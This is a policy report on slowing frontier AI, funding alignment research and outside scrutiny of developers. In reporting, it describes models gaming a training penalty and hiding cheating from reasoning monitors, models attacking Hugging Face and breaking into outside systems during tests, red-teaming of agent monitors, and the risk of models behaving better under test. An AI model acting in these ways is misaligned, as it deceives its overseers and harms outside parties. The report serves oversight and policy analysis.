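### Has any government slowed its own developers?

Governments have held back products, but none is publicly known to have ordered a frontier developer to stop training. The American restriction on Fable 5 in mid-2026 affected who could use a finished model. OpenAI had already decided to delay Astra when the White House learned of the delay. The Chinese Communist Party could probably halt a training run quickly, but there is no public record that it has. No consortium has had a frontier model whose development it could slow.

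The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could already require American companies to slow frontier development, with almost no preparation. If so, the lack of a specific law does not fully explain why it hasn't done so, and the reason may partly be a lack of will.

State legislators have come closer than Congress to requiring AI developers to slow down. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a very large model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before training such a model, they would have needed the ability to shut it down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents but doesn't give anyone the power to halt a training run.

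Congress has spent much of its effort debating whether to override such state laws. Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that states have led AI regulation so far but that calls for new federal restrictions are growing. Democrats won the House of Representatives in November, after a campaign in which many voters turned against AI and data centres. Their House leader, Hakeem Jeffries, has called AI regulation a top priority. A bill would still have to pass the Senate, and would then need either President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto.

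### A legal speed limit

In his November essay, Amodei outlined what such a bill might contain. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. The government could then block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk to the public, but it would have to follow a defined administrative procedure, which is meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Amodei suggested that a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, could decide when a pause was necessary.

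Officials would have to decide how much risk is unacceptable even though nobody can measure it well. Lifland expects people to dispute these decisions whatever the procedure, but still prefers them to letting companies judge their own work. Amodei likes the idea of making permission depend on safety because it rewards companies for building safer models. The AI Futures Project would rather limit how much computing power companies may use for AI research. Inspectors can count chips more easily than judge alignment, so a cap would be harder to challenge, but it would hold back a careful company as much as a careless one.

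Amodei separately proposes a waiting period. AI already helps to build AI in routine ways, such as writing code that filters training data, and he does not want to forbid that. The danger is that models will build their own successors without people understanding or intervening. To separate the two, a model with significantly greater capabilities would be barred from helping to make future frontier models more capable for its first 60 to 90 days. An agency could make the wait much longer.

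A fixed wait can cause a proportionally larger delay as development speeds up. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company needs 180 days to get from one model to the next, and that AI later cuts this to 30 days. A 75-day wait would add at most 42 percent to the first interval and 250 percent to the second, while a 14-day wait would add at most 8 and 47 percent. The increases could be smaller because the company could carry on with its older models during the wait. The effect would also depend heavily on who decided whether a new model was "significantly" more capable. A company could try to avoid the wait by making many small improvements, which is presumably why Lifland called it generous to assume that the rule would cover them all.

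David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term means that an industry uses regulation to protect itself from competition. The charge fits the plan's compulsory tests and audits better than its waiting period. A rich company can afford tests and audits more easily than a new one, so they could help Anthropic keep smaller rivals out. The waiting period would give rivals time to catch up with whichever company had just built a more capable model, and that company is often Anthropic.

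Amodei also accepted some rules that would be inconvenient for Anthropic. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages saying that states should be free to regulate more strictly in most areas, and that obeying a federal AI law should not protect a company from being sued. But supporting such a law is much less of a burden than obeying it, and Congress has not yet made Anthropic obey one.

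### Slowing down together

Each company would lose less from a shared slowdown, because no rival could use the time to overtake it. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government, in the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They were asking for the means to slow down if it became necessary, not for an immediate halt.

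Amodei went further in September and said companies must slow the improvement of their models now. Altman and Elon Musk, who controls the rival developer xAI, backed the call, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026). Altman had told OpenAI's staff that week that the company might slow its most advanced work, and suggested the leading developers were close to a pact. The accord Trump announced later that month was mainly about oversight, and as far as outsiders know, the companies have still not agreed on a common pace.

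These endorsements required almost no sacrifice. Musk also signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and launched xAI that July.

Competition law is one obstacle to a pact. In the United States, it generally forbids rivals to agree to limit what they produce or when they sell it, and a good motive may not excuse them. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting its argument that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings and bridges. A promise by several AI companies to delay their next models could look like the same sort of agreement. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need the government's support.

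The legal obstacle is real but limited. The law lets any company slow down on its own, and it lets companies obey a speed limit that Congress imposes on all of them. It therefore better explains why the chief executives have not signed a private pact than why none of them has gone much further alone.

### Washington and Beijing

An American speed limit would leave Chinese developers free to catch up. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of them. The extra year or two hoped for in the September essay is at least as long as that lead, so the United States probably could not take that time without slowing China down or persuading it to wait too.

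Amodei wants to try both. Mowshowitz lists three bills that Amodei supports (Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security) as ways to restrain China while American companies take more care. If such measures lengthened the American lead, the race models suggest the leader would have more room for caution. But the measures could also convince Beijing that Washington was trying to win the race, making a joint slowdown harder to negotiate.

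The AI Futures Project would first pause American AI research, partly to show China that the United States was serious, then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei rejects a pause as "infeasible and undesirable" because an authoritarian state might then build the technology first. The two sides disagree mainly about how long alignment will take. Lifland expects alignment to need many years of slower development, more than any plausible lead would allow. Amodei thinks developers can make the risks "very small" with the right choices, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

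Official contacts between the United States and China on AI are at an early stage. The two governments held their first talks on the subject in Geneva in May 2024. In November 2024 President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 the White House established a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in a footnote to the November essay.

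A hotline could keep one government from mistaking an escaped AI system for a deliberate attack, and using it would not slow either country's AI development. A joint slowdown would require much more of both countries, because each would have to let the other check what was running in its data centres or accept the risk that its rival was still training AI systems.

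## Who pays for alignment research?

Delaying a dangerous system helps only if researchers use the time to make it safer, and somebody has to pay them. Companies willingly fund some alignment research because it improves their products. Other research would help everyone about equally, so each developer has a reason to let others pay for it.

### What customers will pay for

A language model that has only been pretrained just continues text. If someone types a question, it may produce several more questions, as an exam paper would. In 2022 OpenAI used human examples and ratings to train a small model to follow instructions. People preferred its answers to those of GPT-3, a model more than 100 times larger. This alignment research gave OpenAI a better product that was cheaper to run.

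Hardly any customer, by contrast, will pay extra for research into whether a model three generations from now would deceive its testers.

In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues argue that markets may provide too little safety because companies bear its costs but cannot capture all its benefits. A public good is something nobody can be kept from using and that one person can use without leaving less for others. A low risk of AI catastrophe fits this definition because a company that reduces the risk also protects its rivals and their customers.

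A company can keep a new alignment method secret, but then its rivals' systems stay dangerous, and the company could be among the victims if one of them escaped control. This gives it a selfish reason to publish what it finds, but not to pay for as much research as everyone needs.

### A firm with a fifth of the benefit

Suppose that spending *x* billion dollars on alignment research is worth 20√*x* billion dollars to the world, so that each extra billion achieves less than the last. (The formula is invented.) If a firm receives a share *s* of the benefit, its net gain in billions is

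20*s*√*x* − *x*,

which is largest when

*x* = 100*s*².

Beyond that point, another dollar of research brings the firm less than a dollar.

| Who decides | Share of the benefit | Best spending for the decider |
|---|---|---|
| One firm | 20% | $4 billion |
| One state | 25% | $6.25 billion |
| A consortium deciding jointly | 50% | $25 billion |
| Everyone together | 100% | $100 billion |

The firm receives a fifth of the benefit but spends only $4 billion, a twenty-fifth of what would be best for everyone. More firms with the same share would not raise the total, because once one has spent $4 billion, none of the others gains by adding to it. Five such firms would therefore spend $4 billion between them, and each would prefer that another paid.

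The size of the shortfall depends on how quickly the returns to research diminish. In the earlier example, each $5 billion of precautions halved the risk, and the owners spent a sixth of the ideal amount even though they bore less than 3 percent of the expected harm.

The state's share in the table is roughly the American share of the world economy. A state that size would gain enough from the research to spend $6.25 billion on it even if nobody else contributed. The economist Mancur Olson called a group with such a member "privileged", and Blomquist and colleagues suggest that great powers might provide AI safety in this way. A consortium covering half the world economy would spend four times as much as the state, but only if compulsory dues kept its members from relying on one another to pay.

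A state might also share less of what it learned. Blomquist and colleagues point out that some safety research also makes AI more capable. For example, OpenAI's work on making models follow instructions led to ChatGPT. A government that saw AI as a military advantage would hesitate to give such a method to a rival, even if the rival's models endangered the government's own citizens. A national project could therefore spend more on safety research than a company and still do less for everyone else's safety, if it classified the results.

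### Google publishes a mistake

Companies give away some safety knowledge. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to this reasoning.

The model learned to mention its cheating less often. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the run, words associated with cheating became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with cheating became 26 percent more common in the solutions. The share of cheats that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. If the 26 percent is a fair measure of how much more the model cheated, unmentioned cheating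 roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the penalty was applied without access to the reasoning, the model mentioned cheating about as often at the end as at the start.

Rivals can now avoid this mistake without making it first. A developer that repeated it could end up with a model that looked more honest while cheating more. Google had to admit an embarrassing error, but sharing the lesson had few other drawbacks. The run was small, already finished and not part of any product, and the result would not help a competitor build a more capable model.

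In another informal report, a Google DeepMind team wrote that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seemed to come from pretraining and from imitating examples, not from later reinforcement learning. The team had expected otherwise and thought other safety researchers should know. Neither case shows how much alignment research Google pays for or which findings it withholds.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

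In July 2023 OpenAI made the most specific promise of this kind. It said it would devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to working out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves, and it set up a "superalignment" team to solve the problem within four years.

The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused its requests for chips and had never given it anything close to the promised share.

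Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, it would soon have covered a much smaller share of the company's computing capacity, because the 20 percent applied only to what the company had in 2023. OpenAI has said that its capacity grew from about 0.2 gigawatts that year to about 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. A fifth of the 2023 capacity is about 2 percent of the 2025 capacity. The promise also had no deadline before the end of the four years and no outside auditor, so people learned only from employees that OpenAI had not kept it.

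### What companies say they spend

Amodei wrote in September that Anthropic had always devoted a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing the risks of AI and informing the public about them, but he gave no number. Cheng pointed out in November that Anthropic's public roadmap of high-priority safety goals included none for alignment. Anthropic does a lot of alignment research anyway, so the omission is weak evidence about its spending, but it leaves outsiders with no stated target against which to judge the work.

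Staff counts are rare and soon out of date. In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that about 30 people there had been working on AGI safety and that departures had left about 16. These were his own estimates, and they depended on whose work he counted. OpenAI had well over a thousand employees at the time.

Companies have no common definition of safety work. One might include the staff who stop a chatbot from explaining how to make a weapon, which is useful work but doesn't show whether the model would resist being switched off. Another might count all the computing power it uses to make models follow instructions, most of which it would have used anyway. Staff numbers are also becoming less informative as models do more of the research. Ten people with thousands of AI agents may achieve more than a hundred people without them, so the computing power a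 company gives to alignment probably matters more than its headcount.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a broader comparison. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, published the fourth edition in July. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to 3 June. The grade most relevant to alignment, "existential safety", covers a company's strategy for controlling very advanced AI, its internal monitoring, its technical safety research and its support for outside researchers.

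| Company | Overall | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | F |
| xAI | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

Existential safety was the weakest area across the industry. Reviewers called the companies' efforts "entirely inadequate" and objected that much of the research aims to detect dangerous behaviour rather than prevent it. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. It also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally.

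The nine companies face similar market pressure, yet their grades differ a lot, so competition alone doesn't determine how much a company does for safety. But the grades are averages of expert opinions, and each reviewer decided how to weight the evidence. The grades also reward disclosure, so a company that did good work in secret would get a poor grade. Four of the nine did not answer the institute's survey. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the scores do not certify how safely any model performs in use. The panel finished before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, and it did not grade any government.

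### What governments spend

Among government institutes for testing frontier AI whose budgets are easy to compare, Britain's is the best funded. The British science ministry planned to give the AI Security Institute £66 million in 2025–26 and £60 million a year for the following four years, enough to maintain its existing work (DSIT, 2025). In October 2026 the government added £120 million, equal to half the planned total for those four years (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The same package included £165 million for defences against biological threats.

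The American counterpart, CAISI, is much smaller. For the 2026 financial year, Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million of the $55 million or more that Federal Budget IQ lists for AI work at its parent agency. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) puts CAISI's budget at about an eighth of the British institute's.

Some members of Congress want to spend more. In June a House committee unanimously approved a bill authorising $20 million a year for the centre. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). An authorisation only sets a ceiling, and Congress would still have to provide the money.

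The American government spends much less on its institute than the British government does, although the calculation above would predict the reverse. The American economy is several times larger, so the United States has more to gain from avoiding a catastrophe, and it hosts the companies most likely to cause one. Other agencies in both countries also fund safety research, so the two budgets understate the totals. Much of the money also pays for testing companies' models, which can reveal a problem without solving it.

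Frontier companies could easily outspend both institutes. If Anthropic spent 1 percent of the $81.3 billion from its share sale on alignment research that customers would not pay for, it would be spending about ten times the British institute's planned annual budget. A government that led a frontier project would presumably also have a much larger budget than the institutes. Officials would decide how much of it went to alignment, and so far they have not treated alignment as an expensive problem.

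### Paying together

The Alignment Project, a fund run by the UK's AI Security Institute, is the closest thing to a consortium for alignment research. Its backers include the Canadian and Australian governments' AI safety institutes, OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business and several charities. By February 2026 it had £27 million for 60 projects in eight countries, an average of £450,000 per project, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total.

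The fund lets backers share the cost of research, and its grants can include computing power that universities would struggle to afford. But contributions are voluntary and the sums are small by the standards of frontier AI. In February the government said a second round would open in the summer. The AI Security Institute later said on its *The Alignment Project* page that applications were closed and a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though it expected to offer other grants.

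Governments have also tested models together. Nine countries and the European Union launched an international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. In 2025 members jointly tested AI agents in several languages for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and hacking skills. They also wanted to improve their testing methods, because institutes can get different results from the same model if they set up a test differently. That December the network replaced "safety" in its name with "measurement, evaluation and science".

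This cooperation is useful and fairly cheap, since each institute pays its own staff and learns from the others. But it is weak evidence that governments would share the cost of a large alignment programme, which would require some of them to pay much more than they do now.

### Could a government hire the researchers?

Britain's experience suggests that a government can hire good people on a modest scale. The AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead OpenAI's governance team, and its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The institute offers recruits computing power and early access to the best models, and it is designed to work more like a start-up than a ministry.

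The institute cannot match company pay. It has advertised research posts at up to about £145,000 a year, while frontier companies pay experienced researchers several times as much, often partly in shares. Some people will accept less money for work they consider important, but a national project might need thousands of them. Such a project could avoid civil-service pay scales by leaving researchers on a private contractor's payroll, as the Pentagon does with aircraft engineers.

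Staffing is also a difficulty. In the June debate that Roll Call describes, Obernolte also proposed removing a cap on how many "critical technical experts" CAISI could hire, but withdrew the amendment because the right number was not yet clear. ABC News reports that the centre's director was dismissed within days of being hired in April, and that the next one resigned after a few months. Researchers with secure, well-paid jobs have little reason to join an organisation that changes directors so often. Leike's departure from OpenAI suggests that they also care about having enough chips for their experiments. A government that led the frontier could choose to provide those chips.

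Secrecy could exclude many of the best candidates from a national project. The think tank MacroPolo found that 38 percent of leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than in the United States. Not all of them specialise in alignment, and some have since become American citizens, but a project that cleared only citizens for its most sensitive work would lose a lot of talent. A consortium could recruit from every member country, but if it left out China, as Forethought's design would at first, it might still have to turn away many of the researchers whom American companies already employ.

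## Who has accepted outside scrutiny?

Alignment researchers may find a serious problem and their managers may carry on anyway. Two OpenAI employees warned executives about weak monitoring, and outsiders learned of it only months later, from a newspaper. Outside scrutiny can expose such problems sooner. Its four main forms differ in how much outsiders can see and how much they can stop.

| Form of scrutiny | What outsiders can learn | What they can stop | Example |
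|---|---|---|---|
| Published reports | What the developer chooses or has to describe | Nothing directly | Safety plans under California law |
| Tests before release | How a nearly finished model behaves when tested | Usually nothing | METR's test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Embedded evaluators | How the developer trains, uses and monitors its models | Nothing, unless the developer agrees | METR at Anthropic |
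| Power to block | Whatever evidence officials can demand | A release, or in principle a training run | American restrictions on Fable 5 |

Outside scrutiny works best when reviewers can both detect a dangerous model and block its release. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that tests before release detect 30 percent of dangerous models and embedded evaluators detect 70 percent. Suppose also that a developer acts on 40 percent of the warnings it is free to ignore, while an official with the power to block releases acts on 90 percent. If the developer decides, tests prevent 12 percent of dangerous releases (0.3 × 0.4) and embedded evaluators prevent 28 percent. An official who sees only test results prevents 27 percent, slightly less than the evaluators do without any power to block. An official who sees the evaluators' findings prevents 63 percent.

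### Why tests before release miss so much

Until recently, outside evaluators usually received a model shortly before the public did. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is too late. First, a misaligned model could do serious damage while its developer is still using it internally, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. Second, much of the risk depends on the developer's procedures, such as whether it monitors every copy of a model, and evaluators can't learn anything about these by testing the model. Third, a model may behave better than usual if it recognises that it is being tested.

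The attack on Hugging Face supports the first two reasons. No test before release would have covered the internal prototype that was mainly responsible. Apollo Research has been working to become an embedded evaluator, so it would benefit if companies accepted its argument, but the example is hard to rebut.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

Anthropic has published more about giving evaluators continuing access than its rivals have. Amodei promised in September to give an outside team the same kind of access as an employee, and the company announced in October that METR had started. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six METR employees have desks and company equipment and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names two other evaluators, the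 biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

METR's first big project under these terms was to estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked at the company for eleven weeks, holding about fifteen interviews and studying internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no money. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

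The public has to take much of this scrutiny on trust. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings and can require redactions only in categories agreed beforehand, but it decides what belongs in those categories.

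Even so, METR's access revealed something that Anthropic's public report did not. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, where the company's central estimate was a speedup factor just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it "plausible" that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

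METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Embedded evaluators are there to judge such borderline results, which a company has an interest in reading as passes.

METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic in May, finding that the company's February risk report did not support its conclusion about automated research. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version. It also reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks earlier that spring attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and had found several new weaknesses.

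### Can METR hold Anthropic back?

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants, and METR is too close to the people it examines. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a shared research centre where some of those employees also work. An accountant with similar ties to a client might have to give up the audit.

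The objection about independence is only partly convincing, because METR has published findings that must have been unwelcome to Anthropic. The objection about authority is harder to dismiss. METR can tell the public that a threshold may have been crossed, but it can't delay a training run. Anthropic could also end the arrangement when the findings were most inconvenient, though doing so would be conspicuous. Anthropic has said it will propose by 15 December how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence. Such support might give evaluators a standing similar to that of bank supervisors.

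Staffing limits how much METR can find. Two and a half people might fully answer one question in eleven weeks, but they could read only a tiny fraction of what Anthropic's models do every day. They would have to rely on AI systems to search the records, possibly including the models under suspicion.

Anthropic also opened its records to METR after its models broke into outside systems during tests. It signed an agreement for METR to investigate for at least eight weeks. METR could read transcripts from before and after the incidents, and Anthropic's staff were allowed to share confidential information with it.

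### What the other companies allow

Most of the publicly documented outside reviews of Anthropic's rivals have been shorter. Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in a month-long trial, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, that examined whether AI agents inside the companies might start running without permission. All four gave METR access to internal models. METR said the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it noted in the report.

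METR also tested GPT-5.6 Sol before OpenAI released it. Outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face, compared with METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic. METR lists Amazon among its past partners for such assessments, but not xAI or any Chinese developer.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence was supposed to make outside evaluation normal. Leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it with President Trump on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

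1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure they do not hack other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

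This covers training as well as finished models, so a company that took it seriously would need something like an embedded evaluator. But the accord creates no legal duty and sets no penalty for ignoring it. The auditor is the only outsider, and an auditor who found the controls inadequate could only report this to the board. Basu reports that Amodei called the accord "a start", while David Sacks credited Trump's leadership with getting the companies to accept responsibility for safety.

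A signatory might hesitate to break its word openly because a president can punish a company informally, as happened to Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon. But that pressure depends on what the president wants, and Trump wants the companies to press ahead.

### What the law requires

Two laws bind the companies whether or not they volunteer. One is California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, which covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework. They must also send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, which tests before release would miss. All covered developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also bars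 reprisals against employees who warn the authorities about a catastrophic risk.

SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish reports. A company must describe how it uses outside evaluators but doesn't have to use any. It can also redact trade secrets and anything that might endanger security. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and Anthropic's share sale raised more than 80,000 times that amount. Lawsuits are probably a more serious threat, because a false safety report could become evidence.

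The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice also calls for independent evaluators, with some exceptions. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it in 2025, but Meta refused. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, examine a model or appoint experts to do so, and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is more. It can also order a company to withdraw a model from the European market.

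That is a power to block, and a legislature wrote the rules for using it. But it mainly covers models sold or offered in Europe. A company could respond to an order by withholding the model from Europeans while continuing to train its successor in Texas. The Commission's powers were also only four months old in December 2026, so there is very little experience of how it uses them. The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a government that took over frontier development for those purposes would not be bound by the strictest existing law.

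### Washington's unpublished framework

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), set up a voluntary review of new models. Companies can show a model to the government for up to 30 days before sharing it with "trusted partners", such as power grid operators. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models the review covers, using classified tests of their hacking ability.

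This scrutiny is narrow, and would not cover a model that deceived its developers but was a mediocre hacker. The review also takes place before a model leaves the company, but not before the company uses it to build the next one. Just Security notes that the order does not explain what the 30 days are for, though press reports suggest that officials want time to find and fix vulnerabilities in other people's software. If so, the review protects the country more from a model's users than from the model itself. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the same shift in American policy, from making AI safe to making it secure, and warns that a voluntary scheme has gaps if major developers don't take part.

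Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, showing that the government could block a model without the scheme. The Brennan Center (2026) described the controls as a chaotic ban on use by foreigners. Anthropic's frontier models then stayed offline for 19 days, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026). On 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it opened the model to everyone only after officials approved in July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the review is now voluntary in name only. The centre is left-leaning and opposes the president, but these events support its description.

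Officials had finished the framework for the reviews by 3 August but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Two days later, Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the White House did not plan to publish it. The framework was still secret on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed open questions about it, including which models it covered and whether it barred companies from showing them to foreign governments. Such a ban could shut out Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the few outside bodies with long experience of testing American models.

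The government may also have restricted its own testers. De Mooy writes that days after the order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. The restriction was evidently incomplete, because in July CAISI and its British counterpart published joint results on Kimi K3, a Chinese model. If the government reports the weaknesses of a foreign rival's model but not those of American ones, the public gets a distorted picture.

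On the scale above, Washington has claimed the power to block models without accepting much scrutiny of how it uses that power. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) calls the result a series of case-by-case interventions without clear rules. A company cannot easily prepare for a test whose standards it doesn't know, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials stopped a model because it was dangerous or because they disliked its maker. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) adds that the NSA both sets the standard and applies it, so nobody with the right expertise can catch its mistakes. The federation proposes bringing in research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which already do secret work for the Pentagon and take no money from the developers.

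### China's registration rules

China has had formal power to block AI services since 2023. Before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public, a company normally has to register it with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, and pass a security assessment. By the end of March 2025 the regulator had registered 346 services and published their names.

The assessment follows a detailed standard, which requires the company to assemble at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, from inciting subversion to infringing copyright. The company must also show that the model refuses at least 95 percent of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of a set it should answer. Regional officials can then run their own tests. China is more open than the United States in that a Chinese developer can read the standard it has to meet.

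But few of the 31 risks involve losing control of a model, and internal models are exempt. The inspectors also belong to the state that steers the industry. The authorities can inspect a Chinese company at almost any time, but foreigners, journalists and the Chinese public can find out very little about what the inspectors learn.

### Who would inspect a government's secret project?

If the American government led at the frontier, its testers would be checking their colleagues' work. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 directs national security agencies to make sure that the AI they adopt is reliable and controllable, but mostly leaves that judgement to the agencies. Outsiders would need another way to scrutinise government AI, and the history of secret programmes gives a fair idea of how well the options work.

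Congress controls the money and can hear secret evidence. In 1944 the War Department told a few congressional leaders about the Manhattan Project because it needed their help to hide the cost. The intelligence committees that Congress created in the 1970s see much more, but their members may be unable to use what they learn. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden knew that the NSA was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. At a public hearing, he asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the agency collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "No, sir", and secrecy rules kept Wyden from correcting him. The public learned the truth three months later because Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked documents.

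Judges had also known about the phone records. A secret court had repeatedly approved the programme since 2006 after hearing only the government's side. An ordinary appeals court found it unlawful in 2015, after the leak gave opponents enough evidence to sue. The government can also ask a court to exclude evidence that would reveal state secrets. The Supreme Court first recognised that right in 1953, in a case brought by the widows of three civilians killed in an Air Force bomber crash. The justices accepted the claim of secrecy without reading the accident report. The report became public decades later, and it described poor maintenance and contained almost no secret information.

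Inspectors general work inside government departments but also report to Congress. They can be effective, as in 2004, when the CIA's inspector general wrote a highly critical secret report on the agency's interrogation of prisoners. However, the defence secretary can stop an inquiry by the Pentagon's inspector general on national security grounds, as long as Congress is told. President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not give the inspectors their jobs back. The Pentagon also has an independent testing office, which published criticism of the F-35 for years. Defence Secretary Hegseth cut its staff by about half in 2025.

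Whistleblowers can tell an inspector general or an intelligence committee about an urgent problem. In 2019 an inspector general judged a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine to be credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence at first withheld it from Congress. An engineer on a secret AI project would also need to find someone with the clearance to hear the warning and the knowledge to understand it, and could go to prison for taking it to the press instead.

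Allies are the least dependable inspectors of a national project because the host government can end their access. British scientists worked at Los Alamos during the Second World War, but the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 ended most of the cooperation.

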